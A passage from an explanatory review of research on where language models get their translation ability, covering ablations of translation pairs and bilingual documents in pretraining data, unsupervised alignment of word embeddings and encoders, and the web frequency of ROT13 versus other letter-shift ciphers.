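They trained scaled-down versions of PaLM with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each on about 105 billion tokens. They sorted the training examples into four groups: English (84.4 per cent), other single languages (14.1), bilingual text without detected translations (1.0), and text with translation pairs (0.5). Then they removed the groups one after another, starting with the translation pairs, and replaced each with more examples from the next group. The model without translation pairs was therefore trained on extra bilingual text without detected translations.

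These are the results for the four high-resource languages:

| Training data | 1B, into English (BLEU, no examples) | 8B, into English (BLEU, no examples) | 1B, out of English (chrF, five examples) | 8B, out of English (chrF, five examples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 12.5 | 24.0 | 30.9 | 47.7 |
| No translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 | 18.7 | 44.7 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 15.8 | 40.7 |
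| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 8.0 | 25.8 |

Half a per cent of the data was responsible for 7.4 of the smaller model's 12.5 BLEU. Removing the rest of the bilingual text, which by then made up a larger share of the corpus, cost only another 1.2. With five examples in the prompt the small model still lost 5.9 BLEU into English without the pairs, so their contribution went beyond explaining what the prompt wanted. (The paper also reports translation into English with five examples for the last two rows, but the figures for those two conditions are identical throughout, which looks like a copying error.)

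The larger model depended on the pairs much less. Without them, it lost 1.8 BLEU with no examples in the prompt and 3.0 with five. These losses were 7.5 and 10 per cent of its score, compared with 59 and 40 per cent for the small model. Briakou and colleagues write that a fourfold increase in parameters roughly halved the absolute effect. The increase from 1 to 8 billion is eightfold, so the effect seems to fall more slowly with size than they imply. They also caution that the 8B model was probably undertrained, because it was given no more text than the small one.

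The 8B model trained only on text tagged as English still scored 17.3 BLEU when translating into English. It could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, where many words resemble their English counterparts. Its training data also contained some foreign text that the language tagger had missed.

### The same sentences, together and apart

In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) kept all the sentences in the training data but separated each from its translation. They trained models with 1.1 billion parameters on up to 167 billion tokens, mostly English web text with 0.19 per cent Indonesian and 0.12 per cent Chinese. They mixed about 4.5 billion tokens of Indonesian–English and Chinese–English sentence pairs from public translation datasets into this text. They put the language's name before each sentence, following the layout of the pairs in PaLM's corpus.

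In one model, every sentence stood next to its translation. In another, the researchers shuffled the English sentences, so that each Indonesian or Chinese sentence came before a random English one. A third got only the Indonesian and Chinese halves. The table shows BLEU without examples in the prompt:

| Added text | English to Indonesian | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese | Chinese to English |
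|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.49 | 1.52 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| Indonesian and Chinese sentences only | 2.38 | 5.92 | 0.81 | 3.72 |
| Both halves, shuffled apart | 1.98 | 14.69 | 1.01 | 4.50 |
| Translation pairs, spread through training | 21.95 | 27.48 | 12.08 | 7.40 |
| Translation pairs, at the end of training | 35.91 | 35.36 | 9.62 | 10.73 |

The third and fourth rows use the same sentences, so adjacency alone made the difference between 1.98 and 21.95 BLEU into Indonesian. The loss of coherence from shuffling matters little here, because the added data was mostly a list of separate sentences. A more serious worry is that the shuffled data may have hurt translation, because a model that repeatedly sees an Indonesian sentence followed by an unrelated English one learns that the second doesn't depend on the first.

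Even so, the shuffled model scored 14.69 BLEU from Indonesian into English, well above the 5.92 of the model without the English halves. Having the same content in both languages therefore helped even when no page paired the sentences. There was no similar gain from English into Indonesian, where five examples in the prompt raised the shuffled model's score only to 3.31. These results suggest that bottom-up learning can teach a small model to understand some Indonesian, but not to translate into it.

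*OpenSeal* (2026) continued training an existing model on English sentences paired with their translations into Southeast Asian languages. A control run replaced the translations with unrelated text in the same languages. The model trained on real pairs scored 31.12 when translating out of English and 38.04 when translating into English, while the control scored 22.03 and 23.19. The control's scores are hard to interpret because the original model may have seen many translations before the experiment.

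Qorib and colleagues also found that the order within a pair matters. At the end of training, they gave some models pairs in one direction only. The model that saw English followed by Indonesian scored 44.19 when translating into Indonesian and 0.07 when translating into English. The model that saw the reverse order scored 41.91 into English and 0.02 into Indonesian. The training loss explains part of this, because a pair with English first trains the model to predict Indonesian from English, but not English from Indonesian. But the model without any added pairs had scored 1.52 from Indonesian into English, so one-way training must also have damaged some existing ability, and the outputs were often nonsense. Qorib and colleagues see a possible link with the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn that B is A. Web pages presumably vary in which language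 they put first, which would protect a model from this.

Timing also had a large effect. When the pairs came at the beginning of training, the model learned to translate, then lost the ability completely once the pairs ran out. In a shuffled web crawl, natural pairs appear throughout training.

The team trained each model only once, so small differences in the table mean little. Scores for translation into Chinese without examples look especially unstable. Discarding low-quality pairs raised one such score from 9.62 to 24.20, but the two models scored almost the same with five examples. The Indonesian gaps of 13 and 20 BLEU between the third and fourth rows are probably too large to be chance.

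These pairs were all added deliberately, so the experiment bears on implicit supervision only by analogy. To study natural pairs, Qorib and colleagues examined which individual words the model without additions translated correctly. Among words of similar frequency, it did better on those that appeared somewhere in the corpus within 2,048 tokens of their translation. This suggests that the natural pairs helped, but words that appear near their translations may also be easier to translate for other reasons, such as more of them being names or technical terms.

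### Pages in two languages without translations

Some bilingual pages contain no translations, and the experiments on PaLM's data suggested that these matter less than pages that do. Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained twelve models from scratch, each with 1.35 billion parameters, with four models for each pairing of English with French, German or Spanish. Every corpus drew on 60 billion tokens of web text in each of its two languages.

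They looked for bilingual documents in two stages. First, a language identifier gave each sentence $i$, of length $l_i$, a score $p_i$ for each language. From these they computed the document's overall share of each language and the entropy of the mixture:

$$P_{\text{lang}} = \frac{\sum_i l_i\, p_i^{\text{lang}}}{\sum_i l_i}, \qquad H = -\sum_{\text{lang}} P_{\text{lang}} \log P_{\text{lang}}$$

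A document in one language has an entropy of 0, and an even mixture of two has 0.69 (with natural logarithms). Documents above 0.1, about 5 per cent of the corpus, went on to the second stage. This threshold is low, since a document crosses it when about 2 per cent of its text is in a second language. A large language model then classified about 2 per cent of the corpus as really bilingual and sorted those documents by how the text in one language was related to the text in the other.

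Fourteen per cent of the bilingual documents, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the corpus, contained translations. Many of these followed a few strong document conventions. Among the biggest English–French sources, theses with abstracts in more than one language supplied about a third of the translated documents, and dictionaries and Airbnb listings about 15 per cent each. Another 72 per cent of bilingual documents alternated between languages on a shared subject without translating (code-switching), as on Pinterest or in forums. The remaining 14 per cent combined languages by accident, such as an English article with a French notice about Flash Player.

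For each language pair, Shao and colleagues trained one model on everything and one without any bilingual documents. They trained a third with only the translated documents put back, and a fourth with only the code-switching ones. All prompts contained five examples. The BLEU scores were:

| Direction | Everything | No bilingual documents | Translated documents restored | Code-switching restored |
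|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Average as published | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

Removing 2 per cent of the documents cut the average by more than half, and restoring the small translated portion brought nearly all of it back. (The last three published averages are a little too low. The rows above them average 10.3, 21.2 and 13.8.)

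Shao and colleagues' conclusion that code-switching contributes very little fits their results for German but not for the other languages. Code-switching documents recovered 7.7 of the 13.1 points lost from Spanish into English, and 5.3 of the 13.3 lost from English into French. One possible reason is that the category includes articles with foreign quotations and terms. Writers often explain a foreign term when they use it, so such a page would contain a little translation. Some of the difference between languages may also be chance, since there was only one model per condition.

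### Wrong language, wrong words

A low BLEU score can reflect output in the wrong language as well as poor translation. Shao and colleagues checked the language of 1,000 English-to-German outputs from each German model. The model trained on all the data wrote German 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 43.6 per cent for the model trained without bilingual documents. Most of the second model's other outputs were in English, which scores essentially no BLEU. The prompt included five examples of the task, so a misunderstood instruction doesn't fully explain the result. PaLM, a vastly larger model, wrote in the right language 99.9 per cent of the time when given five examples.

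The model's German outputs were also worse, falling from 17.4 BLEU to 7.70. Restoring the translated documents fixed both problems (89.7 per cent of outputs were in German, and those scored 17.8 BLEU), but restoring the code-switching documents did not fix either (45.2 per cent, 6.21 BLEU).

To estimate roughly how the two failures combine, suppose that outputs in the wrong language score zero and that BLEU is a simple average over sentences, which is not quite true. The full model then gets $0.866 \times 17.4 \approx 15.1$, and the model without bilingual documents gets $0.436 \times 7.70 \approx 3.4$. Correcting only the choice of language would raise the second score to 6.7, and correcting only the wording would raise it to 7.6. Both are about half of the full model's score or less.

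The caption of the table with these results gives quality scores of 25.1 and 18.5 BLEU, but the table itself gives 17.4 and 7.70. If the caption were right, output in the wrong language would explain most of the loss, and poor wording would be a minor problem. The table's figures are more believable because they imply overall scores of about 15.1 and 3.4, close to the 16.2 and 5.0 that the two models got on the full test. The caption's figures imply 21.7 and 8.1.

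Shao and colleagues also read 100 of the German outputs from the model trained without bilingual documents. The model usually conveyed the main point but lost the details. "The students should receive a grant immediately" came out without "immediately", and a man who was a hero to "his kids and his wife" became a hero to his family and his wife. One might expect this pattern from bottom-up learning. "Kids" and "family" appear in similar contexts, so ordinary text gives only weak evidence about which German word matches which English one, while a dictionary entry gives the match directly. Measurements inside the model are consistent with this explanation, since whole sentences still match across languages much better than single words do.

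### Questions and reasoning

Removing the bilingual documents hardly changed other abilities. On a question-answering test with the passage in one language and the question and answer in another, exactly correct answers fell from 30.4 to 27.5 per cent. On a second test, which lets the model copy its answer from the passage, they rose from 21.7 to 23.2 per cent. The small loss on the first test may be a loss of translation ability, since the model had to answer in a different language from the passage.

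Shao and colleagues also tested inference, paraphrase recognition and common sense, and describe the results as stable to within 1 or 2 per cent. Most were that stable, but in French one score fell by 4.7 points and another rose by 4.8, presumably because of noise.

This stability is weaker evidence than it looks. The understanding and reasoning tests mostly pose a German question with German answers, so a model can do them without connecting German to English. Several scores were also close to chance. The German models got between 22.9 and 25.2 per cent on a science test that usually offers four choices, and about 52 per cent on a yes-or-no paraphrase test. The removal could hardly lower scores that were already near chance. The question-answering tests are better evidence because they require both languages, and the effect on them was small.

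### Larger models and leaky filters

Experiments on models of around a billion parameters consistently find that natural translation pairs account for about half of a model's translation score, or somewhat more, in the common European languages. It is unclear whether this holds for much larger models. Only one of these measurements used a model above 1.35 billion parameters, and that 8B model's score fell by 10 per cent or less without the pairs. Computing time is one obstacle to testing larger models, since each of Shao and colleagues' small models took about 6,100 hours on a single A100 graphics processor.

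The shrinking effect has two possible explanations. Larger models may be better at learning a language without the pairs, or better at learning from the few pairs that every filter misses. In the second case the ability still depends on implicit supervision, and the ablation failed to remove enough of it. Briakou and colleagues consider both possible, and their method would have left in anything shorter than a sentence. Shao and colleagues' threshold likewise keeps a long English article that explains one French phrase.

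Work on Japanese provides some evidence that language filters can let other languages through. For *Pretraining a Japanese-Only Large Language Model for Studying Second Language Acquisition*, a March 2026 conference paper that was not peer reviewed, Matta, Huang and colleagues wanted a corpus free of English beyond the odd everyday word. They started with what was supposedly the Japanese portion of a larger collection. Their filter discarded 29 per cent of its documents, including essays with a full English version and vocabulary lists that paired 門 with "gate". A second model, trained with a looser filter that allowed lines with up to 100 Latin letters instead of 20, learned noticeably more English grammar than the strictly filtered model.

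Matta and colleagues print one translation example, in which the original sentence says that a noise came two seconds later and things began to shake. The model trained with the looser filter produced "I have heard of the sound of two seconds." The one trained with the strict filter produced "It is right you want to your whole life in Seattle." Matta and colleagues removed English of every kind, so their results don't isolate the effect of translation pairs, but they suggest that a model can learn a good deal from what a moderately careful filter leaves behind. Training the same 8B model with several filters of increasing strictness would show whether its translation ability keeps falling as the last pairs disappear.

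Languages distant from English need separate tests, because Shao and colleagues used only Latin-script languages. These share many names, numbers and similar-looking words with English, which can help a model line up the languages without translations. When Briakou and colleagues removed all non-English text from their 8B model's training data, the model kept some ability to translate Latin-script languages but none for the others. Sentence pairs therefore probably matter more for Chinese or Arabic than for French.

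### Corpora that contain translations on purpose

Developers increasingly add translations to pretraining data. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) cites PaLM 2, Poro and Gemma 3 as examples. How well such a model translates is therefore weak evidence of how much it learned from sentence pairs that web pages happen to contain.

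In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) machine-translated about 100 billion tokens of English web text into 36 other languages, producing 4.8 trillion tokens. In tests on five European languages, models trained on this text needed about 72 per cent fewer tokens to match models trained on text originally written in those languages. Models trained on text by Norwegians still did better on Norwegian tests of idiom and local culture. Idahl and colleagues also describe two similar collections: TransWebEdu, with up to 1.7 trillion tokens in nine languages, and FineTranslations, which contains text translated into English from more than 500 languages.

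A developer can train on such documents separately or place each one next to its translation. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*, compared the two approaches using 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on English documents from TransWebEdu and their French translations. The model trained on separate documents reached 22.43 BLEU after 200 billion tokens, averaged over both directions. Qorib and colleagues' model trained on shuffled sentences scored far lower when translating into Indonesian, probably because it was trained on much less text in its second language and the two halves of its corpus didn't have exactly the same content, as the English and French halves did. Two corpora that people wrote independently would have much less content in common. The English pages may also have contained some naturally occurring translations.

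More surprisingly, the model that always saw a document beside its translation did worse, finishing 12.74 points lower after falling close to zero at one point in training. Its BLEU scores seem to understate what it had learned. After 120 billion tokens, Huang and colleagues measured how much better each model predicted a passage when it followed the same passage in the other language. They subtracted the benefit of an unrelated foreign passage to isolate the effect of matching content. The matching passage lowered the loss by 1.00 to 1.32 per token for the models that had trained on paired documents at some stage, and by 0.72 to 0.87 for the model that had not. This made the average correct token about three times as likely for the first group and a little over twice as likely for the other model. Some of that benefit would come from copying names and numbers, which takes no knowledge of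 French.

The model that translated best was trained first on paired documents and then, for the last 20 billion tokens, on separate ones. At 120 billion tokens, it scored 34.03 BLEU in French, compared with 19.25 for a model trained only on separate documents. In Swahili, which has far less text on the web, the same two methods gave 13.18 and 9.07. Reversing the order, with paired documents last, gave 22.34 in French but only 1.54 in Swahili, although that model did as well as any on the comprehension tests.

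## Aligning two languages without translated text

The models that Shao and colleagues trained without bilingual documents could still translate, though badly. Some of that ability may have come from bilingual pages that the filter missed. A system that only matches words is much simpler than a language model, and it shows more clearly how much can be learned from text in two languages kept strictly separate.

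### Rotating one vocabulary onto another

In *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), Conneau, Lample and colleagues started from word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, in this case 300, which a training program adjusts until words from similar contexts have similar lists. Each word is then a point in 300-dimensional space, with "cat" near "dog". The team used embeddings from a program called fastText, trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, and kept the 200,000 most frequent words.

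Training starts from random numbers, so the coordinates in two such spaces aren't comparable, but the distances between words might be. If "cat" lies near "dog" and far from "Tuesday", the same should be true of *gatto*, *cane* and *martedì* in Italian. If all the distances agreed, rotating one space (and perhaps reflecting it) would lay every word on its translation. Mikolov and colleagues noticed in 2013 that the spaces were similar enough for this sort of mapping, but they needed 5,000 known word pairs to find it, while Conneau and colleagues later found it without any.

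They began with a contest between two learners. A small network, the discriminator, receives vectors from both languages and guesses which language each came from. Training improves its guesses, and at the same time adjusts the matrix $W$, which rotates the source vectors $x_i$, to make the guesses worse. With $y_j$ for the target vectors, $W$ has to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_W = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(\text{target}\mid Wx_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(\text{source}\mid y_j)$$

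where $P$ is the discriminator's estimate. When the discriminator can no longer do better than chance, the two clouds of points have the same overall shape and orientation. By the symmetry argument, that alone doesn't guarantee that each word lies on its translation, but real vocabularies are lopsided enough for most frequent words to end up close.

The second step refines the rotation. The program takes frequent words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages and treats them as a dictionary. If the columns of $X$ and $Y$ hold the vectors of these pairs, the best rotation has an exact solution:

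$$W^* = \arg\min_W \lVert WX - Y\rVert_F = UV^{\top}, \qquad U\Sigma V^{\top} = \mathrm{SVD}(YX^{\top})$$

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is a standard way of factoring a matrix. The program in effect makes its own labelled pairs and then trains on them.

A last correction deals with "hubs", words that lie close to a great many others and so turn up as the supposed translation of far too many. For each word, the program computes $r$, its average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, and scores a candidate translation by

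$$\mathrm{CSLS}(Wx,y) = 2\cos(Wx,y) - r(Wx) - r(y)$$

which marks down words in crowded regions. Even the decision when to stop training used no translations. It relied on the average similarity between 10,000 frequent words and their supposed translations, which rose and fell with the true accuracy.

The test was to translate 1,500 words, choosing each time among 200,000. The table gives the percentage correct, with the result of a rotation learned from a 5,000-word dictionary for comparison:

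| Direction | Contest only | With refinement and hub correction | Learned from a dictionary, with hub correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 71.3 | 83.3 | 82.9 |
| English to French | 70.4 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| English to German | 63.1 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| English to Russian | 29.1 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| English to Chinese | 18.5 | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| English to Esperanto | 13.5 | 28.2 | 29.3 |

For the western European languages in the table, the method did slightly better than the dictionary, perhaps because refinement could use more than 5,000 words. For Russian and Chinese, it scored 8 to 10 points below the dictionary. Even a good word list isn't enough to translate sentences well. When Conneau and colleagues translated Esperanto sentences into English word by word, the output scored 14.3 BLEU and mistranslated *mi* ("I") as "sorry".

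### Where the search fails

Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, ran the same method on more languages. They also tried skipping the adversarial training and starting the refinement from words spelled identically in both languages.

| Language pair | No pairs (% correct) | Starting from identical spellings (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
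| English–Spanish | 81.89 | 82.62 |
| English–Polish | 46.83 | 52.63 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.06 | 46.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.71 | 39.22 |
| English–Finnish | 0.09 | 28.01 |
| English–Greek | 0.07 | 42.96 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00 | 31.45 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.62 | 24.35 |

Distance between the languages doesn't fully explain the failures. Estonian and Finnish, which are close relatives, do align with each other, but Greek is related to English and failed, while Hungarian and Turkish are unrelated to English and gave usable results. Lack of text doesn't explain the Finnish failure either, since training on a corpus of 1.7 billion words also gave a score of zero. Søgaard and colleagues suspect that grammar is the cause, particularly in languages where a content word takes many forms, but eight language pairs are too few to settle this.

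The zeros arose mostly because the search failed to find a decent rotation, not because the text lacked the necessary information. A decent rotation existed in every case, since starting from identical spellings produced one. About one run in ten, from a different random start, brought Estonian, Finnish and Greek up to the level of Turkish. Shrinking the vectors from 300 numbers to 40 raised Greek to 24.17 per cent and Finnish to 15.33.

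The method also failed for reasons unrelated to the languages. The English–Spanish score fell to 0.00 when the researchers made one set of vectors with a different variant of fastText. It fell nearly to zero when one corpus was Wikipedia and the other came from parliamentary debates or medical documents, although matching domains worked well. Conneau and colleagues had seen a smaller drop between corpora, with English–Italian accuracy of 66.2 per cent on Wikipedia and 45.1 on general web text. The dictionary-based method lost about as much. They attributed most of the difference to the corpora and suggested that the Wikipedias use words in similar combinations. Søgaard and colleagues call Wikipedia "near-parallel".

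### Shared names and numerals as hidden pairs

Identical spellings made alignment work for Greek and Finnish where it had otherwise failed. Strings such as "1945", "Madrid" and "internet" look the same in many languages, so each serves as a translation pair. Perhaps every success without supplied pairs depends on them.

The rotation method can't exploit them directly. It receives only vectors, so "Madrid" in the English space and "Madrid" in the Spanish one are two unlabelled points like any others. Conneau and colleagues also mention that the fastText training data contained no digits, which made an earlier method that started from shared numerals useless on their data. Søgaard and colleagues found, to their surprise, that English words with an identically spelled Spanish translation were harder than average: 45.94 per cent correct, against 62.42 for words without a lookalike. (Both figures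 are below the overall 81.89, so they presumably come from a different set of test words.)

A language model trained on several languages at once usually has one vocabulary for all of them, so "Madrid" is the same token in each, and what the model learns about it in English applies in Spanish. Multilingual BERT, a Google model that learned to fill in hidden words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages, could often do a task in other languages after training on it in English. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (Pires, Schlinger and Garrette, 2019) tested how much shared tokens alone could contribute to this ability. An English-only BERT's accuracy at finding names in foreign text depended on how many pieces of words the languages shared, and was near zero when their scripts differed.

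K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, removed the shared tokens. They replaced every character of the English Wikipedia text with another, far away in the Unicode table, and called the result Fake-English. It keeps the grammar and content of English but shares no letters, digits or names with any other language. They trained BERT models on Fake-English plus one real language, then trained them further on labelled examples in Fake-English. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so random guessing would be right about 33 per cent of the time.

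| Tested in | Trained with real English | Trained with Fake-English |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 72.3 | 70.9 |
| Russian | 66.4 | 65.7 |
| Hindi | 60.1 | 59.6 |

Removing every shared name, numeral and borrowed word lowered scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points. The Spanish result is the most informative, since Hindi and Russian shared little with English to begin with. On a second task, finding names in text, Spanish and Hindi did no worse with Fake-English, while Russian scored 2.9 points lower.

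All the text in the English Wikipedia was converted to fake characters, including quoted Spanish phrases, while English phrases in the Spanish Wikipedia were left unchanged. No page could therefore show a Fake-English word next to its Spanish translation. No filter for bilingual documents can guarantee this, so the result is probably the cleanest evidence that a model can align two languages without seeing translations. Shared words can help, as Greek and Finnish show, but they are not essential.

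### What the two languages have to share

K and colleagues tested what still connects Fake-English to Spanish. To isolate word frequency, they replaced the real text with random words drawn at their usual rates. Accuracy fell to between 34.4 and 36.3 per cent, close to guessing, although a model trained on random words could hardly have learned what they meant. Shuffling the words within sentences reduced accuracy less. At the highest setting, it fell from 70.9 to 62.5 per cent for Spanish and from 59.6 to 43.1 for Hindi. A good part of the alignment therefore seems to come from which words occur together in a sentence, with word order adding to it. Depth also helped, since with the number of parameters held roughly constant, the gap between Fake-English and Russian narrowed from 21.6 points in a one-layer model to 11.3 in a 24-layer one.

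Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, took the idea into a miniature laboratory. Their corpus was an easy-to-read New Testament of 17,000 sentences. They gave each of its 2,048 tokens a duplicate with a new identity and trained small BERT models on both versions, at under 40 minutes per run, which let them repeat every condition five times. Their score averages how well a model matches words and sentences across the two versions, from 0 to 1:

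| Change to the model or the text | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| No random words in place of hidden ones | 0.68 |
| Separate start, end and "hidden word" markers | 0.66 |
| Separate position signals | 0.30 |
| All three of these changes | 0.12 |
| A much larger model | 0.58 |
| A much larger model with separate position signals | 0.01 |
| One language written backwards | 0.01 |
| A different half of the text for each language | 0.25 |

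A position signal is a vector that encodes a token's place in the sentence. BERT normally uses the same position signals for all languages, which gives it a common reference even if the languages share no words. Random words also matter because BERT's training sometimes replaces a hidden word with an arbitrary one, which may come from the other language.

Dufter and Schütze conclude that shared positions, shared markers, random replacement and a limited number of parameters are all necessary. Their table doesn't support a claim that strong, since dropping only the markers or only the random replacement made little difference. The experiment also exaggerates the role of position, because the fifth word of an English sentence is always the fifth word of its copy, which isn't true of any pair of real languages. When they repeated the experiment with Wikipedia text in English, German and Hindi,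 writing German backwards lowered accuracy in German on the inference task from 57 to 41 per cent, still above the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

They argue that size matters because a small model has to reuse the same parameters for both languages, while a large one can learn each separately. The effect probably depends on size relative to the amount of text, since K and colleagues, using gigabytes of Wikipedia instead of one short book, found little difference between models with 133 and 283 million parameters.

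Sharing parameters during training may not be necessary. Dufter and Schütze cite a 2020 result by Artetxe, Ruder and Yogatama that neither a common vocabulary nor joint training is essential. They also cite a finding by Conneau, Wu and colleagues that BERT models trained on different languages develop similar internal structure. If so, joint training mostly removes the need to find the rotation afterwards.

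The last row of the table concerns a subtler kind of hidden pairing, which is shared content. In the main runs, both "languages" had exactly the same content. When each got a different half of the New Testament, the score fell from 0.70 to 0.25, although the models also learned the text itself less well. Together with the failures across domains, this suggests that bottom-up alignment relies on shared subject matter. Two encyclopedias describe the same cities, wars and animals because their writers chose the same topics. This overlap provides help that two arbitrary collections of text would not, though it isn't a document convention.

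### Why sentences match better than words

Fake-English has so far told us about models that fill in gaps. For models that predict the next token, Shao and colleagues measured alignment inside the networks they had trained with and without bilingual documents. They used 3,000 translated sentences and 2,000 word pairs from the dictionaries that Conneau and colleagues had published. At several of the 24 layers, they counted how often an item's translation was its nearest neighbour in the other language (per cent):

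| Layer | Sentences, all documents | Sentences, no bilingual documents | Words, all documents | Words, no bilingual documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 60.6 | 55.9 | 40.7 | 19.7 |
| 12 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 68.7 | 55.1 |
| 23 | 81.2 | 79.4 | 25.5 | 18.4 |

Without bilingual documents, sentence matching barely changed at layer 12, but word matching fell by 13.6 points there, to 55.1 per cent, and by more than half at layer 6. Shao and colleagues put the sentence loss at under 2 per cent, which overlooks the 4.7-point drop at layer 6. Identical spellings can't explain much of the 55.1 per cent. If each word went into the model alone, pairs with identical spellings would match at every layer, so they made up at most 5.8 per cent of the test, the share that matched at layer 0. However, the filter let short glosses through, so some of the 55.1 per cent may still come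 from translations shown in the text.

A sentence is easier to match because the model can be slightly wrong about each word. Suppose it knows only that one word means some close relative, another some kind of payment, and a third something to do with schools. Very few of 3,000 sentences will fit all three, so the model can find the right one without knowing exactly what any of the words means. A translator has to choose specific words one at a time, and BLEU gives credit for matching runs of up to four words. If words came out right independently at the layer-12 rates, four in a row would be right 22 per cent of the time with bilingual documents and 9 per cent without. This is only a rough illustration, since real translation uses context, but it shows how a moderate loss in word matching can become a large loss in translation. It doesn't explain why the models so often answered in the wrong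 language.

Most reasoning tests use one language at a time, which hides this weakness. K and colleagues mixed languages in their inference test. A model that scored 70.9 per cent with both sentences in Spanish scored 57.9 when the first was in Fake-English and the second in Spanish. With Hindi in place of Spanish, the score fell from 59.6 to 45.7. They suggest that the model decides by comparing words and phrases in the two sentences, which is where an alignment learned without translated text is weakest.

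### Translating between text encoders

The rotation idea has since reappeared in work on text encoders, the kind of model Briakou and colleagues used to find sentence pairs. Different encoders give the same passage unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors from one encoder's space to another's without using any passage encoded by both. They take this as support for a strong form of the "Platonic Representation Hypothesis", the conjecture that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world.

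Their method, vec2vec, trains small networks to carry vectors into a common space and out again. Like Conneau and colleagues, they use discriminators. They add a requirement that a vector translated from space 1 to space 2 by $F_1$, and back by $F_2$, should return to where it began:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CC} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\lVert F_2(F_1(x)) - x\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\lVert F_1(F_2(y)) - y\rVert^2$$

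A translator could swap two passages, swap them back on the return, and still satisfy the round-trip term perfectly, so another term penalizes changes in the similarities between passages. In the pair of encoders that Jha and colleagues examined most closely, removing either term cut accuracy from 91 per cent to zero.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on two sets of a million short passages, with no passage in both. They then translated new vectors and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the right one. Between encoders built on different underlying models, it was right 82 to 100 per cent of the time, while untranslated vectors did no better than chance. (Encoders with the same underlying model were often compatible from the start.) On medical records, which were not in the training data, the range for different underlying models was 1 to 60 per cent. Jha and colleagues describe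 the accuracy there as high, which fits the average similarity between translated and true vectors better than it fits the matching results. In one case the similarity was 0.82 but only 1 per cent of the matches were right, so a translated vector, as with words and sentences, can land in roughly the right region without identifying the correct record.

The main complaint in Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, is that vec2vec is expensive and unstable. Jha and colleagues themselves kept the best of several random starts. Dar sorts the vectors in each space into clusters and computes the similarities $S_{ij}$ between cluster centres. The program then looks for the pairing $\pi$ of clusters in space A with clusters in space B that makes the two patterns of similarity agree best:

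$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\sum_{i,j} S^A_{ij}\, S^B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}$$

This is the reasoning that matched *siarc* to "sharks", applied to topics. From the paired clusters, the program fits a rotation and refines it, much as Conneau and colleagues did. Dar reports matching or exceeding vec2vec's accuracy using 60,000 vectors and an ordinary processor. That weakens the case for vec2vec's machinery but supports its premise, because a nearly rigid rotation can only work if the two spaces have almost the same shape. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies Dar's procedure to brain recordings from different people.

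These results are suggestive at most about aligning languages. Jha and colleagues drew both training sets from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers, so the sets shared a domain, which aligning English and Spanish word vectors had required. Both sets were also in the same language.

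## Letter-shift ciphers: why ROT13 is easier than its neighbours

K and colleagues invented Fake-English for an experiment, but internet users have long disguised English with a letter-shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 13, HELLO becomes URYYB, and with a shift of 2 it becomes JGNNQ. To decode a message, the reader moves each letter back the same number of places. The two shifts are equally simple, and a program can switch between them by changing one number. But people on internet forums settled on a shift of 13, which they call ROT13 (for "rotate by 13"), to hide spoilers and puzzle hints from readers who might see them by accident.

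If a language model decodes ROT13 much better than ROT12 or ROT14, this is probably because people habitually use ROT13, since the rule is no harder for the other shifts. Few other cases allow such a close comparison. "TL;DR", for instance, has no equivalent that people happen not to use.

### Counting ciphers on the web

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) estimated how common each shift is by searching C4, a large public corpus of web text. Their search terms were "shift cipher", "Caesar cipher", "rot13" and its equivalents for the other shifts, and phrases such as "the next letter in the alphabet". They checked the matches by hand, because ROT2 is also the name of a gene, and counted each document once. A shift of 13 was by far the most common. It appeared in about 60 times as many documents as a shift of 2 and over 100 times as many as a shift of 12. The next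 most common were 1, the obvious choice for a simple illustration, and 3, which Julius Caesar used.

These are counts of pages that mention a cipher, whether or not they contain encoded text. McCoy and colleagues also tried searching for common words in encoded form, but got too many false matches. For example, "stop" with each letter moved back one place is "rsno", which turned up as the initials of the Royal Scottish National Orchestra. The researchers also had to assume that C4 resembles the training data of OpenAI's models, which they couldn't inspect.

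### Common tasks and probable answers

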